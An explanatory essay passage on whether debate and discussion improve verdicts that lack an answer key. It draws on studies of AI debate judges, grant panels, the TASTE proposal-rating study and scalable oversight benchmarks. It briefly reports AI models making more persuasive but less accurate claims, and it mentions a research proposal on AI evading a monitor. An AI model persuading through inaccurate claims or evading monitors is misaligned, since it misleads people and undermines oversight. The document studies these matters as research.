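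AI models may be more willing to take a side when judging a debate than when answering a question directly. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models on questions that divide people, including matters of taste such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When answering directly, the models could choose a neutral option and often did. Then two copies of a model debated the question for three rounds, and a third copy judged the debate and could call a tie. On moral dilemmas, subjective topics and controversial questions, nearly all the models were less neutral as judges than when answering directly.

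Changing the debaters barely affected how often a judge called a tie. Radharapu and colleagues infer that AI judges keep their original stance no matter who argues. The tie rate doesn't fully support this, because a judge could call the same number of ties and still pick different winners. But the inference is consistent with the moral debates, where the judge rarely changed sides when the speakers changed.

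If the fishing-village novel and its rival are on a par, allowing the judge to say so may not be enough, because an AI judge will often name a winner anyway. But a tie isn't always the right answer to a question that divides people. One question in the benchmark is whether parallel universes exist, and presumably one side is right about that.

### Content and delivery

Live debates can be scored in a way that discounts what the audience already thinks. In the American series *Intelligence Squared*, two teams of experts debate a motion, and the audience votes before and after. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) defines the winner as the team whose share of the vote grows more, so a team can win even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

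Zhang and colleagues tracked particular words through 108 of these debates to see who took up whose ideas. During the discussion, winning teams took up more of the points their opponents had just raised, mostly to challenge them. Predictions based on such patterns picked the winner 63 to 65% of the time, while those based on the number of words and turns did no better than chance. This is mildly encouraging for debate, which relies on opponents to answer each other, but a skilful speaker can do that well even with the worse case.

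Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate what the teams said from how they said it. Their computer model divided each of 118 debates from the same series into topics and estimated whether each topic was strong or weak for each side. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people helps the abolitionists however plainly they put it. The model picked 66.1% of winners from style and other features of language alone, and 73.7%, or nine more debates, when it also used the strength of the topics.

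Content therefore seems to matter as well as delivery. But the model learned which topics were strong from the debates that teams won, so "strong" means persuasive to an audience, which may not mean sound. As a partial check, three people who did not know the results rated the topics. They called 44.4% of topics strong for the winning side and 30.1% strong for the losing side. Their agreement was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.32.

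It is also hard to separate a good case from a good arguer, because debaters choose what to talk about. When winning teams changed the subject, they moved to a topic that was strong for them 61.4% of the time, compared with 53.6% for losing teams. The novel's defender would similarly move from the winter chapters to the ending as soon as she could, which requires both skill and a good ending.

### Rating the argument instead of the verdict

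Raters who take more care can agree more closely on how strong an argument is. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, politics, AI safety and other fields. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central the critique's target was to the position and how much damage the critique did. They think people who can't agree on a conclusion can still agree on whether an objection is good.

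One of their examples concerns an argument that moral conclusions can follow from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique objects that the moral claim enters through the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

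To see how far they agreed in general, up to six raters scored 52 critiques independently. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 on average before the discussion, and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Most large disagreements had come from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail. In all but three cases, the raters ended up within 0.3 of one another. They largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

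This is better agreement than Wang and colleagues found, but the conditions favoured it. The raters were collaborators who had talked for hours, and each rater's final scores were part of the average used to measure agreement. Many of the critiques were also plainly bad, and the average overall score in the dataset was just over 0.3. Cooper and colleagues report that strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 were harder to determine, and that the raters sometimes found no concrete reason for their differences there. Competent advocates' arguments about a novel would mostly fall in that range.

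Arguments about novels also depend heavily on the reader's response. One of the three disagreements that remained after the meetings was about an intuition pump, an imagined case meant to draw out a particular intuition. The raters' intuitions affected their scores for such arguments, and Cooper and colleagues note that these intuitions often correlate with a person's view of the conclusion. The defender's argument about page 143 is much the same. If the judge feels no sadness at the salted path, he will probably call her argument weak, so his rating of the argument is hardly independent of his opinion of the novel.

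### More claims and less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that more persuasive arguments tended to be less accurate, which matters because judges respond to persuasion. Its three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. A model tried to persuade each person in the main group of a set position, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

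The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the person's moral values were less persuasive than either. Tailoring the argument to information about the person added only about 0.4 points. Across the eight strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

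The models' claims did not have to be true to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When instructed to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation.

An advocate for the novel could likewise overwhelm the judge with pointers to the text, such as the path on page 143, an echo of it on page 212, and a pattern in the chapter openings. Someone would have to read the chapters to see whether the pattern exists. An opponent with 200 words could not answer 25 such points. However, the people in these experiments talked to one model with no opponent, so the results are better evidence about consultancy than about debate.

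Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, show how an opponent can help judges assess claims with known answers. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, including that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued in debates and consultancies, with reference sources to cite, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

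| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The contrast was clearest among judges with mainstream views, who abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies but 8.6% of debates. For the sceptics, the difference could be due to chance. Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, though still not very informative. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the truth, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25.

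So debate can be useful even when people hold strong opinions. On these claims the better side had an advantage, and debate helped people on both sides of a bitter public argument. But the advocate for a true claim could cite research that supported it, and her opponent had to explain that research away. In a debate about a novel, neither advocate has such evidence. The Danish company's board is an intermediate case, since its advocates can cite shipping costs but not next year's sales.

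### Equally skilled advocates

Defenders of debate can reply that they intend it for two equally capable systems, perhaps two copies of the same model, rather than for unequal ones such as o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both copies could use the same tricks, so neither should have an advantage in skill, and the stronger case should win.

Adding two terms to the Elo formula shows how much of this is right. Suppose the better side has a stronger case worth m points, and the worse side has some unrelated advantage worth b points. With E₁ as the rating of the advocate for the better side, her chance of winning becomes:

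1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁ − m + b)/400))

If the advocates are equally skilled, E₂ − E₁ is zero and only m and b remain. With a 50-point advantage from its case and no unrelated advantage on either side, the better side wins 57% of the time, and holding more debates would make that edge easier to detect. But if the other side has an unrelated advantage of 100 points, the better side wins only 43% of the time, and holding more debates would strengthen the apparent evidence for the wrong verdict.

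When both debaters are equally skilled, their skill may also do more than cancel out. Khan and colleagues found that judges reached more accurate answers when both debaters were more persuasive, which suggests that skill can increase m. Two poor advocates might both overlook the empty school. A skilled defender would point it out, and a skilled opponent would find the line in which the council pays the brother to salt the paths. In Khan's experiments, though, the correct side could quote a story that supported it. If the advocates are better at exploiting the judge's weaknesses than at finding evidence, greater skill on both sides could increase b instead.

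Some positions are easier to argue for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. The opponent can quote a dull sentence from page 143 in ten words, while the defender needs a paragraph about the school, the sister and the path. A short word limit therefore favours the opponent, even if the defender is right. On factual questions, a position is often easier to argue because it is true and evidence for it exists. It is less clear why the sounder verdict on a novel should be easier to explain. Carro and colleagues had their models exchange sides because some stances may be easier to defend. This made the comparison between models fair, but it did not remove the easier stance's advantage within a debate.

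A judge's known taste can also give one advocate an advantage. If both advocates know that the judge dislikes slow books, the opponent can talk about the winter chapters, while the defender has to change the judge's mind or change the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring had a small effect, which suggests that clever wording would not add much to this advantage. The larger problem is that the judge already prefers one advocate's side, as partisan voters on debate.org did. Adding a judge with a different taste would help more than adding a second pair of advocates.

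Letting the advocates choose their sides, as Irving and colleagues do, could make this worse. The models in Carro and colleagues' experiment often chose whichever side suited the judge. If two advocates know that a judge loves slow, sad novels, they might both praise one that is padded, and neither would tell the judge about the padding.

The advantage of speaking second is easier to remove. The advocates can write each turn at the same time, or debate twice, with each side speaking second once. A judge can still prefer whichever argument appears second on the page, so Carro and colleagues also showed the judge the arguments in both orders in their simultaneous debates.

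A less obvious problem with using two copies of one model is that they share an opinion. If the model thinks the novel is good, only the copy defending it argues for what it believes. The copies have equal general ability, but that one may have an advantage because a model can be more persuasive when it argues for its belief than against it. For GPT-4o, the difference was large. This advantage helps the better side when the model's opinion is right and the worse side when the model has misjudged the novel. Two different models that disagree about the book would each defend what they believe, but they would probably not be equally skilled.

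## How to tell whether argument improved a judgement without an answer key

Suppose a judge who has read the fishing-village novel votes against it, hears a debate and then votes for it. Without an answer key, we can't tell from the changed vote whether the judge finally noticed the empty school or gave in to a good talker. The fourth premise of the case for debate, that the judge ends up with a sounder verdict, therefore needs an indirect test. Five measures are available, and each has a weakness.

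| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the group | Whether people who talked to each other give closer verdicts afterwards | They may have copied one another |
| Held-out agreement | How often a verdict matches that of experts who took no part in the discussion that produced it | Those experts may share the judge's prejudices |
| Stability on re-judging | Whether the same judge gives the same verdict when asked again | A biased judge can be perfectly consistent |
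| Side-swap test | Whether a verdict still wins when the advocates exchange sides | A wrong verdict may be easy to argue for |
| Later outcomes | How the work fared after the verdict | Luck plays a part, and rejected works often have no outcome |

Outcomes come closest to an answer key, but they arrive late and exist only for some works. Nobody learns how a rejected research project would have turned out. Winning a literary prize also increases a book's sales, so a jury's verdict can cause the success that later seems to confirm it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the other measures.

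### Panels that agree with themselves

Agreement within a group is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence that discussion improved the group's judgement. Discussion might bring a grant panel's members closer together without bringing the panel closer to other panels, which researchers can check by giving several panels the same applications.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 scientists to review grant applications as they would for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and divided them into four panels. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 real cancer research applications. In each panel, three reviewers first scored each application alone, from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores and the other members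 added theirs. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

| Agreement | Before discussion | After discussion, three reviewers | After discussion, whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

For the applications that panels discussed, agreement rose within panels and stayed near zero between them. In a footnote, Pier and colleagues put agreement on these applications before discussion at −0.22 within panels and −0.01 between them. Their other figures from before discussion cover all the applications, while the later figures cover only the discussed ones. Comparing those two sets understates the rise within panels and makes discussion seem to have driven the panels apart.

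There is some further evidence that the panels moved apart. For the twelve applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points, though the increase was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

Reviewers can agree more after discussion while their panel's score becomes less accurate. Suppose three reviewers make independent errors with a standard deviation of e. The error in their average has a standard deviation of e/√3. If they all adopt the score of whoever spoke best, they agree perfectly, but the panel's error rises to e. The gap between panels therefore grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, and in Pier's experiment it grew by a factor of 1.84. That is roughly what we would expect if discussion replaced three opinions with one, though with so few applications the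 resemblance may be an accident.

One application, which the study calls "Molloy", began with an average score of 3.0 in two panels. In one panel, all three reviewers announced a final score of 4, then changed it to 5 after the chair remarked that they had raised "pretty serious concerns" for such a good score. The other panel left the application at 3.0. The chair may well have been right, but the applicant's result depended on whether the panel included someone who would make that remark.

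An earlier Finnish experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) had a similar result. Pier and colleagues report that the Academy of Finland randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which judged the same 65 health research applications. Discussion did not make the reviewers' scores more reliable, though there was plenty of room for improvement. Guthrie and colleagues put the agreement between reviewers in that experiment at only about 0.23.

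Panels don't always follow their best speaker. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studied 24,897 proposals to a European Union research programme. Three experts scored each proposal separately and then met to agree on a score. The agreed score had a correlation of 0.957 with the average of the three earlier scores, and of 0.913 when one expert had disagreed sharply with the other two. It differed from the average by less than 2 points out of 100 for 61.4% of proposals, and by at least 10 points for 1.5%. Averaging the separate scores would have given nearly the same result for most proposals, though Pina and colleagues think the meetings may matter for the few on which experts differ widely.

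The most direct evidence on how panels combine points comes from a smaller study at the University of California, Irvine. In *Exploring the potential role of community engagement*, Treem, Schneider and colleagues (2018) gave two panels the same four proposals with the same written reviews and scores. The panels made different scoring decisions on all four. One panel considered the large amount of preliminary data in one proposal a major strength, because it might help the researchers win further funding. The other panel thought the data might make the proposal unsuitable, because the grants were for early-stage projects.

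Both panels had the facts right and found the consideration that mattered, but they disagreed about whether it counted for or against, as the two advocates did about page 143. The comparison covers only four proposals, and one panel included people from the local community as well as scientists. But only scientists proposed changing any scores in that panel, so the community members do not obviously explain the difference. The disagreement also had little practical effect, since neither panel ranked any of the four high enough for funding.

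### Experts who discussed proposals in pairs

Held-out agreement is a harder test, because two people can talk each other into an opinion that nobody else shares. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used it in *TASTE* on AI safety research proposals. To find out whether AI models could judge such proposals, they first needed human judgements reliable enough to compare the models with.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three in response to each of 45 questions. One, for example, would test whether an AI system gets better at evading a monitor when it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged the proposals as follows:

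1. Four researchers read the three proposals for a question. Working alone, each gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair talked through its disagreements, for about twelve minutes per question.
3. Each researcher revised the scores and the confidence rating.
4. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher who preferred one proposal to another agreed with the members of the other pair.

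| Researcher's confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose from 53% for all judgements before discussion to 68% for strongly confident ones afterwards. That comparison combines the effect of discussion with the effect of selecting confident judgements. Among strongly confident judgements alone, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Among all judgements it fell from 53% to 49%, which could be chance, so discussion brought no gain without the confidence filter. The other pair had also held its own discussion by then, so this result is much like Pier's finding that discussion did not bring separate groups into closer agreement.

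The discussions may still have helped the researchers learn which of their opinions to trust. Someone who remains sure after hearing a colleague's objections may have better reason to be. Baig and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that the gain came only from combining two people's opinions. For judgements made with strong confidence before discussion, they averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Agreement was 57%, no better than before, and they conclude that the conversation itself added something.

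That does not show that anyone's judgement improved. The averaging test starts from the opinions people felt sure of before talking, whereas the 68% is for those they felt sure of afterwards. A cleaner test would take the second group of opinions and check how often the same researchers' original scores had agreed with the other pair. If that rate were also about 68%, the conversation would have helped the researchers choose which judgements to feel sure of without improving the judgements themselves.

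The 68% also comes from only 58 comparisons, so the rise from 59% could be due to chance. One researcher made 30 of them, and that researcher's agreement with the other pair was 62%, compared with 59% for all their judgements before discussion. The other six who were ever strongly confident after discussion made the remaining 28, and agreed with the other pair on about three-quarters of them.

Agreement was higher still when a researcher scored two proposals at least two points apart. Among judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, it was 83% for these pairs, though there were only 18 such comparisons. Experts agree most about works that are far apart in quality, as with the *New Yorker* stories and the ones by GPT-3.5.

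Held-out agreement can also hide an improvement if the outside experts are unreliable. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and every researcher has the same independent chance p of choosing it. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is:

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% implies that p is about 0.62, so a judge who was always right would agree with one of these researchers only 62% of the time. Even a conversation that made someone infallible would raise held-out agreement by just nine points. This calculation ignores differences in difficulty between comparisons, and the 68% for strongly confident judgements suggests that people felt sure mainly about the easier ones. Because the possible gain in agreement is so small, studies of this kind need many comparisons, or large panels of outside experts whose individual errors cancel.

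### Which disagreements talking can cure

Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The shares in the table come from their study, and the last column is an assessment of what argument could do about each cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share | Can argument remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Usually, by pointing to the text |
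| One did not know about earlier research | 9% | Usually, if the other can cite it |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Sometimes, though they may settle on the wrong reading |
| They differed over how well proposals answered the question | 5% | Yes, if someone clarifies the instructions |
| They had different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% | Partly, because only an experiment would settle many of them |
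| They gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Rarely, though it can bring the difference into the open |
| Other causes | 19% | Unclear |

By this count, discussion could resolve about a third of the disagreements. Misreadings are the clearest example, because an advocate can correct one by pointing to a passage, such as the line about the council's payment.

Disagreements about empirical predictions are harder to resolve. The novel's defender thinks most readers will feel relief on page 280, while her opponent thinks most will have given up by then. A survey of readers would be more useful than further argument, though argument can still help identify what to ask them.

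Different weightings are harder still. In one of the recorded conversations, two researchers disagreed about a proposal to check whether attacks on a model's safeguards leave detectable traces. One valued it as a simple first step that later work could build on. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. After discussing it, they understood each other's reasons but agreed to disagree, and their rankings hardly changed. Two critics could reach the same point over the novel if they agreed that its middle is slow and its ending superb but weighted these differently.

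If that is what divides them, there may be no error left for a debate to correct, so their continued disagreement would not mean the debate had failed. If one of them gave way, that would not show that the verdict had improved.

### AI judges and the limits of consistency

To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements, where a researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs, each with a preferred proposal. They estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

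Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models in August 2026, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Kimi K3 scored 59%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest at 41%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and only Fable 5 beat guessing by more than chance would readily explain. Thinking for longer also helped Fable 5, raising its score from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

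When two proposals answered the same question, the model judges focused on how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to, and this caused some of their errors. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of pairs from the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the 31% rose to 47%. Both same-question figures come from just 18 pairs, but other models showed a similar pattern. A juror who judged novels by how well they fitted the theme of the prize would make the same kind of mistake.

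*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) treats a reviewer's own consistency as a separate requirement from agreement with other reviewers. Baig and colleagues' results with AI models show why both matter. They asked each model for the probability that one proposal was better than another, then asked again, sometimes with the proposals in the opposite order. Qwen3.7-Max changed its estimate by an average of 25 percentage points when the order changed and 16 when it didn't, so its verdict on a close pair could depend on which proposal came first, or change when the same question was repeated. Claude Opus 5's estimates changed by only 7 and 5 points, but it agreed with the researchers only 51% of the time.

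Across the 19 models, those whose judgements shifted more when the order changed tended to agree less with the researchers. Instability is therefore a warning sign, and it is easy to test for. A human judge could vote again a month after a debate, when the speeches are less fresh in memory. If the judge returns to the verdict they held before the debate, the debate probably had only a passing effect. If not, the judge may have learned something or may just have been thoroughly persuaded.

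### Working the side-swap test

The side-swap test separates the effect of the side from the effect of the advocate. Suppose one group of judges hears the stronger of two advocates defend the fishing-village novel and the weaker one attack it. A second, similar group hears the same advocates argue the opposite sides. The novel wins 80% of the votes when the stronger advocate defends it and 45% when the weaker one does.

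Percentages do not add up neatly, because nobody can win more than 100% of the votes, so the calculation uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. If the side and the advocate each make a fixed contribution, then:

side + advocate = ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39

side − advocate = ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20

Adding the two lines and halving gives 0.59 for the effect of the side. Subtracting the second from the first and halving gives 0.79 for the effect of the advocate. So the difference in skill between the advocates mattered more than which side they argued. If they had been equally skilled, the novel would have won about 64% of the votes. On a question where neither side had an advantage, the stronger advocate would have won about 69%.

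The 0.59 measures how easy the favourable verdict is to argue for in front of these judges, and the novel's merit is only one possible reason for it. The judges may have a weakness for sad books, or the word limit may suit the defence. On the Elo scale, 0.59 is about 103 points, which is the sum of any advantage from a better case and any unrelated advantage. The votes would be the same whether the novel's defenders had a case 103 points stronger and no other help, or a case 50 points weaker and an unrelated advantage of 153.

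If both advocates admire the novel, whoever defends it has the advantage of arguing sincerely. Exchanging sides does not remove this advantage, so it is also counted in the side's share of the result. If the advocates disagree about the novel and hold their views equally strongly, the effect cancels out, because both argue sincerely in one debate and insincerely in the other.

Where there is an answer key, a similar subtraction does measure something close to truth. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a score for any method of supervising AI, which they call the agent score difference:

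log(probability the judge gives the true answer when an agent argues for it) − log(probability the judge gives the false answer when an agent argues for that)

If a judge believes an honest agent with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29, so the agent does better by being honest. In a small test on school mathematics problems, debate produced the largest difference of the methods tested. Consultancy did worse than having the judge decide alone.

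One could subtract an advocate's score for arguing that a novel is "not good" from its score for arguing that it is "good", just as one would with false and true answers. The result would show which verdict earns an advocate the higher score, but nobody could tell whether that verdict was the honest one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that methods that do well in experiments with known answers may work only when the truth is available.

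The side-swap test also needs many judges. If 20 people hear each version of the debate, the side's contribution is uncertain by about 0.70 either way, so 0.59 would be indistinguishable from zero. With 100 people per version, the uncertainty falls to about 0.31. The test also can't be used to check its own assumptions, because two results always determine two unknowns exactly. For example, the stronger advocate might be brilliant at attacking books but only average at defending them, and the results would still fit. Adding a third advocate and trying every pairing on both sides would give six results for three unknowns, so a poor fit would be visible.

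The test is most useful for ruling things out. If the side's share is close to zero and the advocate's is large, the vote depends mostly on who spoke for the novel. If the side's share is large, researchers can change something that should not matter, such as by doubling the word limit or recruiting judges who prefer fast, cheerful books, and see whether the share stays large. A share that disappears when the defender gets more words probably came from the word limit. The evidence for the novel is stronger if the share stays large through many such changes, though an advantage that nobody thought to vary could still explain it.

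### From discussion to debate

The reviewers and researchers in the panel and pair studies cooperated. They argued for what they believed, could admit a mistake and scored the work themselves. In a debate, advocates argue for assigned sides and cannot concede, and someone else decides. Results from one setting therefore apply only partly to the other.

Debate probably corrects misreadings, as panel discussion does, and may do it better. If the judge misreads page 143, the mistake nearly always helps one side, which gives the other a reason to point it out. A colleague on a panel has less to gain. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 671 reviewers, one of whom complained that most panel members were too polite to speak frankly about weak proposals. A debate opponent has no such inhibition,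 but she must notice the mistake, and she has no reason to correct one that helps her.

A panel member may conform to keep the peace, or because two colleagues have already settled on a score. A single judge who votes privately after a debate faces neither pressure, so the false consensus of Pier's panels is less of a danger. But many panels also include people in much the same position as a debate judge. They have usually not read the application, and they score it after listening to the two or three colleagues who have. One reviewer in the survey by Gallo and colleagues thought that such people "just decide which of the assigned reviewers they like more". Another had seen assertive members sway quieter ones who had given better reasons.

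These remarks show that some reviewers have seen persuasive skill decide a vote, but not how often this happens. Only 153 people wrote comments, and those who commented on whether discussion affected the outcome or promoted the best science also gave it lower ratings than the rest. Overall, 60% of the reviewers thought discussion promoted the best science, but this is weak evidence too, because people are likely to think well of a discussion they took part in. Gallo and colleagues cite estimates that discussion changes funding decisions in only 10 to 13% of cases.

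It would be risky to apply the confidence filter from *TASTE* to debates and count only confident verdicts. The researchers in *TASTE* became or stayed sure after talking to a colleague who was trying to get the answer right, whereas a debate judge has listened to two people who were trying to win. Persuasion can raise confidence without raising accuracy, as consultancy did in the experiment on scientific and technological developments. Anyone who wanted to use the filter would first have to show that, after a debate, confident judges agree with outside experts more often than hesitant ones do.

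The problem of combining points probably carries over in full to debate. The Irvine panels weighed the same written strengths and weaknesses differently, and assigning sides wouldn't prevent that. Two judges could hear the same debate about the novel, accept the same pointers and vote in opposite directions. One of them may still have improved, so the split wouldn't disprove the fourth premise, but researchers need to study more than one judge and more than one debate on the same book.

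An experiment on the novel could follow Pier's design. Readers would finish the book and record a verdict. Some would then hear an hour-long debate, while others would spend an hour rereading whatever chapters they liked. Different debate groups would hear different advocates, and the advocates would swap sides in half the debates. All the readers would vote again after the hour and once more a month later, and critics who had heard no debate would supply the held-out verdicts. An extra hour with any novel may improve a reader's opinion of it, so a debate would be worth holding only if it did better than rereading.

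## Arguing over whether a strategy is sound

If the directors of the Danish bicycle-trailer company approve the Canadian plan, they can wait three years and find out whether Canadians bought the trailers. Critics of the fishing-village novel have no comparable way to check their judgments. Soundness is still a whole-work quality, and judging it in advance is a fuzzy task, but in principle the plan's results could be used to check both the directors' verdict and any debate that led to it.

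### What a result reveals about a plan

The plan projects losses for two years, so the directors will learn very little from a bad first year. Later results are better evidence, but a sound plan can still fail, or a reckless one succeed, because of events such as a fall in the Canadian dollar or a fire at a rival's factory.

Suppose sound plans succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 30%. A director who was initially 50% confident that a plan was sound should be 67% confident after it succeeds, or 36% confident after it fails. The outcome is useful evidence, but it falls well short of settling whether the plan was sound. A success in Canada also doesn't show what the company would have earned by spending the same money in Germany.

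Studying many plans would average out the luck, but it would take a great many, because even a large improvement in judgement can have little effect on the share of plans that succeed. Suppose half the plans that boards approve are sound, and debate would raise that share to 70%. With the same success rates, the share of approved plans that succeed would rise only from 45% to 51%. Researchers would need nearly 1,100 plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

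Few researchers have run controlled comparisons of forecasts with results, because someone has to carry out the plans. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did so with research ideas about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Reviewers had already scored all the written ideas before anyone carried them out. Each of 43 researchers then received one idea at random, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. New reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects.

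| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, on paper → carried out | AI ideas, on paper → carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone carried them out, and lower on every measure afterwards. The drop in the AI ideas' scores was larger than chance would easily explain, though chance could account for the human ideas' final lead when each idea is counted once. On most measures, an idea's score before it was carried out was only weakly related to its score afterwards. The model dates from 2024, so these results are a better guide to judging plans in advance than to what AI can now propose.

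The later scores are still opinions, but the reviewers had seen experimental results when they gave them. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished projects considered more factors and noticed weaknesses that the earlier reviewers had overlooked. A good opponent might have found some of those weaknesses in advance, but nobody argued over the ideas before the work began, so the study didn't test this.

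### Rumelt's four tests

A director has to vote on a strategy before there are any results. In *The Evaluation of Business Strategy*, Rumelt (1980) accepts that nobody can prove a strategy is optimal or guarantee that it will work, but argues that people can test it for critical flaws. He groups the tests under four headings. The Canadian plan and the questions about it below are invented.

| Test | What the strategy must do | A question about the Canadian plan | Can a line of the plan settle it? |
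|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Avoid goals and policies that conflict | Can the company offer both the lowest price and free repairs in every province? | Often, if both promises are there and nothing reconciles them |
| Consonance | Adapt to the outside world and to critical changes in it | Are parents giving up trailers for cargo bikes? | No, the evidence is in Canada |
| Advantage | Create or maintain a competitive advantage | What stops the established brands from cutting their prices too? | A gap in the plan can show that it has no answer, but no line can show that an answer will work |
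| Feasibility | Avoid overtaxing resources or creating problems nobody can solve | Will the money last through two years of losses? | Partly, since anyone can add up the budget but the losses are a forecast |

Pointing to particular pages works better here than it did with the fishing-village novel, where no page could show that the whole book failed. If a plan forecasts losses of 40 million kroner on page 11 and lists 30 million in cash and credit on page 20, those two pages show that it cannot work as written, however good the rest of it is.

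The defender might repair the fault by borrowing another 10 million, and the directors would then be judging a different plan. The argument would have improved the plan, but a record of only the votes for and against would not show that. Passing the tests is also weaker evidence than failing them. In its summary of Rumelt, Mind Tools notes that a strategy can pass all four and still fail, although it is better placed than one with a known flaw.

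The parts of a plan also depend on one another, as the winter chapters and the ending do. A company that relies on a single distributor has no fallback if the distributor loses interest, but the distributor may have accepted a small margin in return for being the only one. If the directors insist on a second distributor, they may lose the low price the plan depends on. An opponent can list the single distributor, the low price and the two years of losses as separate faults, even though they are parts of the same bet.

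Experts find it particularly hard to agree on competitive advantage. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in technology and business to score about 300 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. Agreement on competitive advantage was no better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.08 among the language technology experts and −0.02 among the materials chemistry experts. For market size, alpha was 0.48 in language technology but 0.08 in chemistry, where there were only four experts.

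Hirota and colleagues report more agreement on the coarser question of which ideas each expert put in the upper half of their own scores. They divided the number of ideas that both of two experts had put there by the number that at least one had. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would get about 0.33, because on average both would pick a quarter of the ideas and at least one would pick three-quarters. The published figures include 0.33, 0.43 and 0.71, so the experts clearly agreed in some cases and agreed little or no more than chance in others.

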